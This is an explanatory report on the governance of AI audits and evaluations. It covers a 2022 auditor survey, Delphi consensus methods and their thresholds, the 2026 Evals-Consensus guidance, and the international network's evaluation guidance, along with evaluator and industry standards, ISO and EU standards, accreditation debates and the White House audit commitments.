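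Respondents also ranked 13 regulatory measures. They put mandatory audits first, a duty to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them second, and systematic reporting of harmful incidents third. Formal accreditation of auditors came near the bottom, and 75 people ranked it last. Auditors would gain work from mandatory audits and face new costs from accreditation, which could explain part of this pattern, but most respondents weren't auditors. People can also oppose accreditation on principle, because it could become a formality or exclude journalists and community groups who have exposed harmful systems without professional credentials.

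The researchers nevertheless recommended formal evaluation of auditors and, potentially, accreditation, which they acknowledged was controversial among practitioners. Their six recommendations therefore reflect partly consensus and partly their own judgement, and citing all six as "what auditors agree on" overstates the result.

Since 2022, support for mandatory audits has spread well beyond the field. News From The States, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), reported that California and dozens of countries wanted them. Auditors also have more documents to agree on. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites a later study by Schiff and colleagues, who found practitioners starting to converge on the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper adds that both remain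 quite broad.

### What auditors said and what they did

In 2022, only 7% of surveyed auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. That is probably about three people, since roughly 45 auditors answered questions of this kind. Most respondents had built their own, and 38% said they used none of the ready-made audit tools listed in the survey, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360.

Reid Blackman, who heads the consultancy Virtue, gave a reason for this besides the field's youth. Ready-made tools calculate mathematical measures of fairness, but a system generally can't satisfy them all at once. The software can't choose which measure suits the case, so a person has to. Auditors could therefore standardise the calculations and still need judgement to decide which ones to use.

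Auditors overlapped more in what they examined. Of the 46 who answered, 78% checked accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, and the same share checked the quality of the training data. Only 52% checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal a decision. A 2022 audit of the CV screener would have been more likely to include a table of error rates than to examine what happens when a rejected applicant complains.

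The gap between opinion and practice was widest on disclosure. Although 82% of respondents wanted mandatory disclosure, when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation. Four linked to results. Several auditors said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented disclosure.

Similarly, 19 of 46 auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation showing they had done so. The researchers couldn't tell why. Some auditors may not have involved anyone, and others may have done it well but under a confidentiality agreement.

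Asked to name the best auditors, respondents mostly chose people who had published their work. O'Neil received nine mentions. Buolamwini, Raji and Timnit Gebru, another researcher known for work on facial recognition, received six each. This suggests that auditors don't lose their colleagues' trust by publishing, although unpublished auditors are also harder to know about. Two of those named had helped write the survey, which suggests that at least some respondents came from a fairly close professional circle.

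### How a Delphi study works

A one-off survey records what people think before they've heard anyone else's reasons. If two auditors disagree because one misread the question, the survey counts them as disagreeing. A Delphi study gives them a chance to find out. It usually goes as follows:

1. The organisers choose a question and decide who counts as an expert on it.
2. They write a list of statements and try out the questionnaire on a few people.
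3. They decide in advance how much agreement will count as consensus and when the rounds will stop.
4. Each participant rates every statement anonymously and can explain the rating.
5. The organisers combine the ratings, summarise the explanations and show both to the whole panel.
6. Participants rate the statements again, and may keep or change their answers.
7. The rounds continue until the panel converges or has clearly settled into disagreement.

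Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe two purposes for this design. Anonymity and shared reasoning help bring out real disagreement, and the rounds remove artificial disagreement, which arises when people misunderstand a definition or haven't thought the question through.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives a small example from a neighbouring field. The researcher Campbell asked 20 information-security practitioners how to defend against social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. Over three rounds, the panel agreed on three main problem areas and a set of countermeasures. A random sample of employees couldn't have done this, because most would have no basis for an answer.

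Organisers often modify the design. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for researchers who study patterns in academic publishing, used an online survey for its first round and an in-person meeting for its second. Participants did not re-rate items that had reached consensus for inclusion or exclusion in the first round. This saves time, but participants cannot reconsider those items after reading an objection. Meeting in person also removes some of the protection of anonymity, because participants know who is speaking.

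The imaginary panel of 20 auditors from the previous section might have reached its verdict on small ethnic groups in two rounds. In the first, 11 of the 20 (55%) agree with the statement "Auditors should report selection rates for small groups". Several of the others comment that a rate based on four applicants would mislead readers. The organisers change the statement to say that auditors should report small groups in a separate table with a warning. In the second round, 16 (80%) agree.

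The panel has made progress, but the five auditors may have kept their views and just preferred the new wording, rather than being persuaded by their colleagues. Readers can only tell if the organisers publish both versions of the statement.

Dropouts can also create the appearance of agreement. Suppose the organisers leave the statement unchanged, nobody changes their mind, and five of the nine opponents don't return for the second round. Support is then 11 out of 15, or 73%. This is why *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* tells researchers to report how many people left between rounds, along with how they chose their experts and what rule they used to declare consensus.

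### The 2026 Delphi on AI evaluation

Evals-Consensus set out to have a broad panel work through a list of specific practices in model evaluation, which nobody had done for audits in 2022. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the plan as, in effect, a preregistered protocol, meaning the organisers committed to their procedure before collecting answers. They sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* identifies David Manheim as the initiative's head of methodology.

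In posts about the results, the organisers reported that 121 people in four groups took part over two rounds. The panel reached consensus on 27 of 32 candidate practices (84%). Many of the practices were broken down into more detailed sub-items, and the panel reached consensus on 73 of the 109 sub-items (67%).

The sub-items drew less agreement, which fits the pattern from 2022. People can endorse a practice such as documenting an evaluation while disagreeing about what the documentation must include. Evaluators need the sub-items to follow the guidance, so the lower figure better indicates how much has been settled.

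Both figures depend on which practices the organisers put on the list, so neither measures how much the field agrees overall. If the organisers had added eight practices that nobody disputes, such as naming the model under test, the result would have been 35 out of 40, or 88%, even though nobody's views had changed, so the results for individual practices are more informative than the total.

Evals-Consensus published its guidance in June 2026, after the Delphi and a public consultation. According to the June issue of AI Evaluation Digest, the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and came with a public statement signed by individuals and organisations from several sectors. The signatures are evidence of goodwill towards the project, but they don't show how many people read the guidance and declined to sign. The Delphi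 is better evidence in this respect because it also counted the people who said no.

The Delphi covered only evaluation, however, and not the other parts of an audit.

### Two thresholds and an invented case

The Evals-Consensus organisers counted a practice as having consensus only if at least 50% of every group endorsed it and more than 70% endorsed it in at least two of the four groups.

Suppose a panel considers whether a second team should rerun every evaluation before publication, and 85% of academics, 75% of policy staff, 55% of evaluators and 45% of developers endorse the idea. The practice passes the second test because two groups are above 70%, but it fails the first because developers are below 50%, so the panel has no consensus.

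A simple overall percentage would depend on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. With 40 academics, 40 policy staff, 20 evaluators and 20 developers, 84 of the 120 participants endorse the practice, or 70%. With 20 academics, 20 policy staff, 40 evaluators and 40 developers, only 72 do, or 60%, even though opinion within each group is the same. Testing each group separately avoids this problem and stops a large group from outvoting a small one.

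The drawback is that a few people can decide the result. If there are 20 developers, 45% is nine people, and one more endorsement would bring them to 50% and the practice would pass. Reporting only "consensus" or "no consensus" would make these nearly identical results look like opposites, so readers need the percentage for each group.

The rule also produces some results that may seem odd. The table below compares it with a plain 75% threshold, which *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* describes as common in the literature, although its own panel used 80%. All the cases are invented, and the four groups are the same size.

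| Support in the four groups | Every group at 50% or more? | Two groups above 70%? | Consensus under the two tests? | Overall support | At least 75% overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, 75%, 55%, 45% | No | Yes | No | 65% | No |
| 72%, 72%, 50%, 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 61% | No |
| 90%, 70%, 70%, 70% | Yes | No | No | 75% | Yes |

The second case counts as consensus even though half the people in two groups don't endorse the practice. The third case doesn't count, although it has much more support overall and at least 70% support in every group. Either rule can be defended. The two-test rule is designed to find practices that some people are enthusiastic about and no group mostly rejects, which is a sensible aim for voluntary guidance meant for all four groups. But a practice can pass both tests when about 40% of participants didn't endorse it, and many readers would expect "consensus"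 to mean broader agreement than that.

The same reasoning applies to the 2022 survey, in which 74% of respondents opposed judging bias by outcomes alone. That majority would have failed a rule requiring support from half of every group, because support was well below 50% among both first-party and third-party auditors.

### A stricter rule for AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used a different kind of threshold in a three-round Delphi with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from AI, who was most vulnerable to each, and who was most responsible for dealing with it. Consensus on vulnerability and responsibility required at least 90% of responses to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

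This rule is stricter than asking whether most people approve. For example, 100 experts might use a five-point scale to rate how responsible developers are for a risk, with 45 giving a 5, 45 giving a 4 and ten giving a 3. Ninety per cent have chosen one of the top two ratings, which would satisfy almost any threshold based on approval. The median is 4 and every rating is within a point of it, but only 45% are exactly 4, so there is no consensus under this rule.

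The two rules also measure different things. Saeri and colleagues measured how closely the ratings clustered at any point on the scale, so if all 100 experts gave a 3, they would have a perfect consensus that developers are moderately responsible. Evals-Consensus counted agreement only if people agreed that a practice was worth recommending.

The clustering rule is more lenient in one respect, because it pools all the experts. If all 272 answered a question, 27 could be far from the median and the other 245 would still make up just over 90%. Those 27 could be every participant from one profession. Under the Evals-Consensus rule, a profession with its own group could have blocked the result.

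Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for their estimates of catastrophic risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, which could mean that everyone said about 21% or that half said 0% and half said 43%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated to how often such outcomes occur.

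Some experts may also have had different harms in mind, according to the paper, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. An audit panel would face the same problem if it rated the "severity" of a biased CV screener without saying whether that meant lost wages, legal violations or humiliation.

Manheim is also listed as a co-author of the risk study, and many of its co-authors served on its panel. The two projects therefore aren't fully independent, which is hard to avoid in a small field.

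### Cost and incentives

Opposition to a practice may have little to do with whether it works. The auditors in the 2022 survey said their two biggest barriers were companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit. Several interviewees attributed the reluctance to legal risk, because a company that looks for discrimination may find it and then have to act. Even when companies agreed to an audit, 28 of 43 auditors had no commitment to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made.

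Incentives can also explain why auditors favoured disclosure but rarely practised it. O'Neil said that clients would not hire an auditor who demanded it. If the law required every auditor to publish, none would lose clients to competitors who kept their audits private. An auditor can therefore support such a rule without publishing voluntarily, and the low rate of publication in 2022 doesn't show that the 82% were insincere.

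Something similar may explain why some practices failed in the Evals-Consensus study. Its first test gives each group close to a veto, so a practice that mainly burdens one of the four groups can easily fail. In the invented case about rerunning evaluations, developers might believe that a second team would catch many errors but expect to pay for it. Academics might endorse the idea partly because they wouldn't have to pay. Evaluators could see it as either extra work or extra income.

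A failed item therefore has several possible explanations. People may think the practice is useless, useful but too expensive, or worthwhile for dangerous systems but excessive as a rule for everyone. If the practice is useless, the field should drop it. If it's too expensive, a regulator or funder could pay for it, or researchers could look for a cheaper version. If it suits only some systems, the guidance could specify which.

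A future panel could separate these by asking how much each practice would improve an evaluation if someone else paid, and whether it should be part of the minimum. A practice that scored high on the first question and low on the second would be a good candidate for funding. Government evaluators also have limited resources. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how an international network of such bodies agreed on some principles for evaluation but left open how to work within those limits.

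Panels can also endorse an item because it takes little effort. Stating the date of a test takes evaluators almost no effort, so a panel would probably endorse asking for it even if it had never prevented a mistake.

### What agreement on a minimum leaves unproved

A Delphi study can support a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger", according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, which adds that the most common error in such papers is presenting consensus as evidence that something works. The 27 practices passed the Evals-Consensus tests because enough participants endorsed them. Showing whether they improve evaluations would take a trial, for instance one with planted faults.

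*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* tests its own assurance framework on two real AI systems to see whether the framework can diagnose problems, suggest suitable fixes and improve the way people work. The paper describes the results as initial evidence. Two systems is a very small sample, and some of the evidence is expert opinion gathered through interviews. Still, a trial on a real system can show that a framework fails even if every expert likes it.

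The minimum may also not be enough. A group-by-group rule tends to remove whatever one group finds too demanding. Even if all the remaining practices are useful, the five that failed could include the one that would have caught the most serious fault. An evaluator could then follow the entire guidance and still miss that fault.

Endorsing a practice also does not predict whether people will follow it, as the 2022 answers on disclosure showed. The simplest way to find out whether people follow the 2026 guidance more consistently would be to sample evaluations published since June and count how many follow each practice.

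## How agreed practices become standards and who decides

Evaluators are free to ignore the Evals-Consensus guidance. A recommended practice gets harder to ignore once a law refers to it, a regulator relies on it or a customer writes it into a contract. First, though, someone has to write the practice down in a form others can follow. In 2026, government institutes, evaluators, AI companies and formal standards bodies were all writing such documents. These groups differ in whom they admit, how they approve a text and how much power they have to enforce it.

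### Government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded the network, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In December 2025, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego for talks with industry and technical organisations.

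In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement. As UK AISI summarised them, evaluators should:

1. decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it;
2. report their methods and reasons so that others can repeat the work;
3. match the test to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
4. check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited;
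5. describe each evaluation separately in the report;
6. make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
7. estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
8. consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

The network also listed five questions it had not settled. Should evaluators use a risk model, meaning an account of how what they measure could lead to real harm? What should they test first when they can't test everything? How much should they publish when details of a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability? How far may evaluators depart from a standard report template? And how should they test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it?

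As in the surveys, members agreed on the principle but not on the details. They thought report templates could be useful but couldn't agree on how flexible to make them. The question about evaluating whole systems matters most to auditors. The CV screener, for example, consists of a model, a prompt, a cut-off and some recruiters. Members agreed that someone should evaluate such systems but didn't settle how.

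UK AISI's summary gives no vote counts and names no dissenters, so an outsider can't tell how firmly each of the ten members backed each point. NIST called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work, including NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that CAISI had recently released for public comment. CAISI wrote the draft in response to a June 2025 instruction from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

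One member founded the network, hosted the talks and brought a draft. The other nine may have agreed with the draft because it was good, but their agreement is weaker evidence than ten institutes reaching the same conclusions separately. NIST also said openly that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network, alongside good measurement science.

The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as building on NIST AI 800-2 and adding advice for third-party evaluators, a term the network uses for people with or without a contract. The guidance links to the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, so the network relied on a text that NIST could still change.

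Individual members also proposed answers to three of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. France's institute recommended first asking which decision the results will inform, then running light tests to see whether deeper tests are worthwhile. These are the views of single institutes, and the questions about risk models and templates remain open.

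### What the network's guidance leaves out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It deals mostly with tests of capability and assumes that the evaluator is using a test someone else has built. The network chose this subject because new evaluators will probably start with such tests. Its guidance leaves out:

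- how to build a new evaluation;
- how to interpret the results;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- agentic evaluations, which test a model that uses tools or carries out long tasks;
- assessments that need a specialist to judge professional-level work;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- studies of how much a model helps people to do something;
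- open-world evaluations, a newer kind of test.

The network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for the rest. Its incomplete coverage of agents is a large omission because companies increasingly use models this way. Members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

The exclusion of propensity and interpretation is a bigger problem for someone auditing the CV screener. A paired-CV test measures how likely the model is to treat two names differently, which is closer to propensity than capability. The guidance mentions hiring, but its example is about whether a business cares more about missing strong candidates or admitting weak ones. Once the auditor has measured a gap between ethnic groups, someone must still decide whether it is large enough to fail the tool.

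The guidance binds nobody. It could still become influential, because its authors are governments, and some of them regulate or buy AI.

Kenya is the network's only African member, and no South American country belongs to it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found people from the Global South are also consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social effects. The paper notes that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe a model may lose that access or face legal threats. People in this position have little chance to build the track record that would get them invited to talks like those in San Diego.

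NIST's consortium on AI measurement is more open, but it also favours organisations with technical staff. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) explains that any organisation with relevant technical capabilities can apply, NIST accepts complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, and members sign a research agreement. A vendor of hiring software could easily meet the technical requirement, while a group representing rejected job applicants might struggle to.

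### Rules written by evaluators

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 (Transluce, *Governance*). The standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, comes with a checklist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1 as covering access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. These conditions apply to the evaluator and the working relationship, so AEF-1 resembles an auditing standard more than a list of criteria for the audited company.

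In September 2026, after several AI companies called for "embedding" outside evaluators in their offices, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. The Forum asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees and be able to publish their findings, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. Finally, it asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

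The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of such terms and mentions early adoption, with links to Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three are evaluators, and one chairs the body that wrote the standard. It will be a better sign of adoption when a company accepts AEF-1's terms from an evaluator whose findings it expects to dislike.

The sharpest criticism of AEF-1 concerns its conflict-of-interest questions. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the company last month or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

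When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in late 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks publicly, and Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from those disclosures, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed them.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the evaluated company from financially controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. A competitor could in principle control the firm that judges the product, though the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's shareholding.

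AEF-1 has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a conscientious evaluator would probably list talks about a future job under it. But the checklist is there for less conscientious evaluators, who are likely to answer only the questions on it. The Forum could fix most of this problem by copying the look-back period that medical and scientific journals already use. Many people in the field have worked for the same few companies, but a long look-back period wouldn't have to exclude them, because they could disclose a past job without withdrawing.

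### Rules written by companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Its report on third-party assessments describes what its member firms do or have considered doing. It sorts these assessments by purpose:

- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
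- **Robustness.** The assessor tests the developer's safety claims with different methods, or tries to break its safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** The assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

If the vendor of the CV screener had tested its model with paired CVs, an assessor could repeat the test to confirm the result, or check last year's application records to see whether the result was robust. The assessor could also supplement the vendor's work by writing a Welsh-language version of the test because nobody at the vendor speaks Welsh. Supplementation is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that it is less about evaluating safety claims. A company that said "third parties assessed our model" could mean any of these three kinds of work.

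The Frontier Model Forum's report repeatedly recommends assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when one is needed. However, the Forum doesn't present the report as a standard. It writes that its members often differ in their aims and approaches, and that prescribed standards don't yet exist. The report also excludes broader auditing practices and assessments of legal compliance.

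Company practice can still enter official standards. In 2025, NIST asked for comments on a planned standard for testing and evaluating AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, responded in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) by asking for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. It also referred NIST to its own report series, including the report on third-party assessments, as a record of practices that had emerged.

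There's nothing improper about this. NIST invited comments from anyone, and the developers know things about their models that nobody else does. But if NIST adopted the suggestion, a company could later say that its procedures matched the official guidance, and readers might take that as independent support even though the industry had supplied the procedures.

### Formal standards bodies

NIST's *Outline* (2025) sets out how this planned standard could become an international one:

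1. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments, which it did until 12 September 2025.
2. It writes a "zero draft", a preliminary text that is as complete as possible, and invites comments on that too.
3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
4. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI.
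5. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members negotiate and approve the text under the usual rules.

NIST expects to have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor. Going through ISO is slow, but it gives other countries a say, and ISO's requirement to resolve sustained opposition protects objectors better than an informal meeting does.

The resulting standard is unlikely to specify which test an auditor should run. NIST decided against prescribing methods because the field is changing too quickly. It planned a general framework for choosing a method, with current methods described in an appendix. In the outline, testing is one way of evaluating a system. "Verification" means checking a system against its specification, and "validation" means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. The CV screener could pass verification because it scores CVs exactly as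 the vendor specified, but fail validation because the specification was for sales staff and the employer needs nurses. This shared vocabulary is useful, but two auditors could adopt it and still choose different tests.

ISO/IEC also has a draft technical specification, 42119-3, on verifying and validating AI systems through simulation, mathematical proof and other approaches. ISO generally issues a technical specification instead of a full international standard when a subject is still developing.

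ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets the criteria the company must meet. Financial auditing likewise has separate standards for auditors and for the companies they audit.

A management-system certificate is weak evidence of how any particular model behaves. The CV vendor could earn one by assigning responsibility for bias, keeping records and reviewing its risks every year, while its model continued to mark down graduates of women's colleges. A good management system makes it more likely that somebody at the vendor will notice the bias, but an auditor would still need to test the tool to find out whether it remained.

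Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. European standards for the EU's AI Act will have more force. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". A company can comply another way, but it then has to show that its approach meets those requirements, so most will probably follow the standard.

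This gives the drafting committees a lot of influence, and their work has been slow. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their first draft for the AI Act, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October.

The European standards matter especially for hiring tools. The AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but the provider normally assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The CV screener's only audit could therefore be a first-party one by its vendor. If a standard's wording on bias testing were vague, the vendor would decide what it meant.

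Outside evaluators have a larger role for the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. The EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show external validity, meaning their results hold in real use.

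### Who shapes the audit market

The firms that carry out audits will decide much of what the committees' standards mean in practice. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann examined the audit provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, along with the industry growing around them. They warned that traditional auditing firms could weaken both laws by bringing their existing strategies and habits to the work. Ambitious research methods might be replaced by whatever the firms could standardise, or lost through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

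Suppose a large accounting firm wins a fixed-fee contract to audit a social media platform in four months. Its own staff review policies and interview managers, and it subcontracts the technical tests to a small company. The small company waits ten weeks for access to data, which leaves six weeks for testing. A study using hundreds of simulated users would take too long, so it runs a simpler test that it can also sell to the next client. Nobody has acted dishonestly, but each year the simpler test looks more like the normal method.

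Traditional auditors are used to keeping evidence, following independence rules and signing opinions that others will rely on, which many researchers have never had to do. That experience is useful, so it would be a mistake to keep traditional auditors out. The greater problem is that the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, whether an accounting firm or a start-up.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that leading AI companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. Developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and given them extremely short deadlines. Even if an auditing standard requires evaluators to take more time, it can't make developers give it to them.

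### The case for a standards board

With so many groups writing rules, the rules may conflict. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2024) argue that producing more standards can be harmful, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. They propose a permanent board to develop auditing methods and update them as AI changes. Their precedents include financial accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, where institutions both write and maintain the rules. They also want audits to cover a system's whole development process and to include ethical questions and the people affected.

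Having many standards lets a vendor try several and publish only the best result. Suppose a faulty CV screener has a 20% chance of passing an audit under any one standard. If its vendor tries five standards and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Real standards would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20% unless all five gave the same result. A single standard, or a duty to publish every result, would remove this opportunity.

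A permanent board could also respond faster than an international committee. If researchers found that a common test missed some type of bias, the board could issue a correction within weeks, and auditors would know which version to follow.

The main drawback of a board is that its mistakes would spread to every auditor. When auditors use different methods, one may catch what the others miss, but if a board chose a poor test for hiring tools, every audit of those tools could miss the same problems. Companies would also have a strong reason to influence the board, since they would need to win over only one body. And a board in one country couldn't set standards for others.

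The board would also face the same shortage of evidence as everyone else. If nobody has tested a method on systems with known faults, board members can only vote on their opinions, and their decision will look more authoritative than it is. The proposal would be stronger if the board had money to run such tests and a duty to publish the evidence behind each rule.

Some questions shouldn't go to the standards board. Kalkar and colleagues think that the verifiers they describe should apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. By the same reasoning, a standards board could tell auditors how to calculate a selection rate for a small ethnic group and leave the lowest acceptable rate to a legislature.

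### Whether to accredit auditors

Accreditation means that an authority checks whether auditors are competent and independent before clients or regulators rely on them. It was among the least popular measures in the 2022 survey, but by late 2026 people in the auditing business were asking for rules. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argued that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing the job badly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. The assessment firm Desai runs already sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

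The argument about undercutting is sound, even though the people making it stand to gain from it. One firm might offer to audit the CV screener for £80,000, using application records, paired tests and interviews with recruiters. Another might offer to read the vendor's policy documents for £8,000. With either report, the vendor could describe its product as independently audited. A vendor that wanted only that description would choose the cheaper firm, and over time the careful firm would have to audit less thoroughly or leave the market.

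Accreditation helps only if the authority examines the right things. If it checks only that auditors have insurance, a complaints procedure and a two-day training certificate, the £8,000 firm will pass. Testing auditors on systems with planted faults would at least exclude people who miss obvious problems.

The best objection to accreditation is that it could exclude capable investigators who lack it. ProPublica's journalists had no accreditation when they exposed faults in the reoffending score, and neither did many of the academics and campaigners who found faults in other systems. If companies only had to grant access to accredited auditors, or courts dismissed findings from anyone else, the public would lose some of its most independent investigators. Large firms could also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.

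A sensible compromise is to require accreditation for audits mandated by law and leave everyone else free to investigate and publish. Only an accredited auditor's opinion would count towards compliance, but a regulator could still act on an outsider's findings.

Accreditation also doesn't change who pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to provide both accreditation and funding, since AI safety claims currently depend on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators they choose. An auditor paid through such a body would have less reason to fear losing a client. But the body could then decide both who may work and who gets paid, so it would need close supervision. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could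 protect AI companies more than people.

### How early to fix the methods

Writing methods into binding rules early makes audits easier to compare and gives regulators something to enforce. It also prevents a common delay in which lawmakers wait for standards while nobody pays to develop them because no law requires it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on advanced AI, calls for outside assessors to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate to the risks it claims to address, as well as whether the developer follows it. The critique acknowledges that no authoritative standard for adequacy exists, but argues similarly that the legal duty should come first and regulators should then write the criteria.

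Writing a method into law risks preserving a poor one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. New York City's hiring law fixed a single calculation, the impact ratio, in 2023, and auditors have published impact ratios ever since, regardless of what other problems the tools might have.

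Some audit requirements go out of date sooner than others. An auditor still shouldn't own shares in the company being audited in ten years, whatever models exist then, but the number of times to repeat a test on a language model may need to change next year. Lawmakers could therefore set the rules on independence, access and disclosure now and, for the choice of tests, refer to guidance that a technical body updates.

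For example, a law could require the CV screener's auditor to report every group that the analysis left out and explain why. The technical guidance could then set the size below which a group's selection rate is too uncertain to use. If statisticians improved the method, the guidance could change without a new law. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit the verdict to the version, setting and uses that the auditor examined. A vendor who updated the model would then need a new review even if the law and the guidance had stayed the same.

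### The White House commitments

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that set no dates. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation, focused on independent audits and internal controls.

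Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to two deadlines in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

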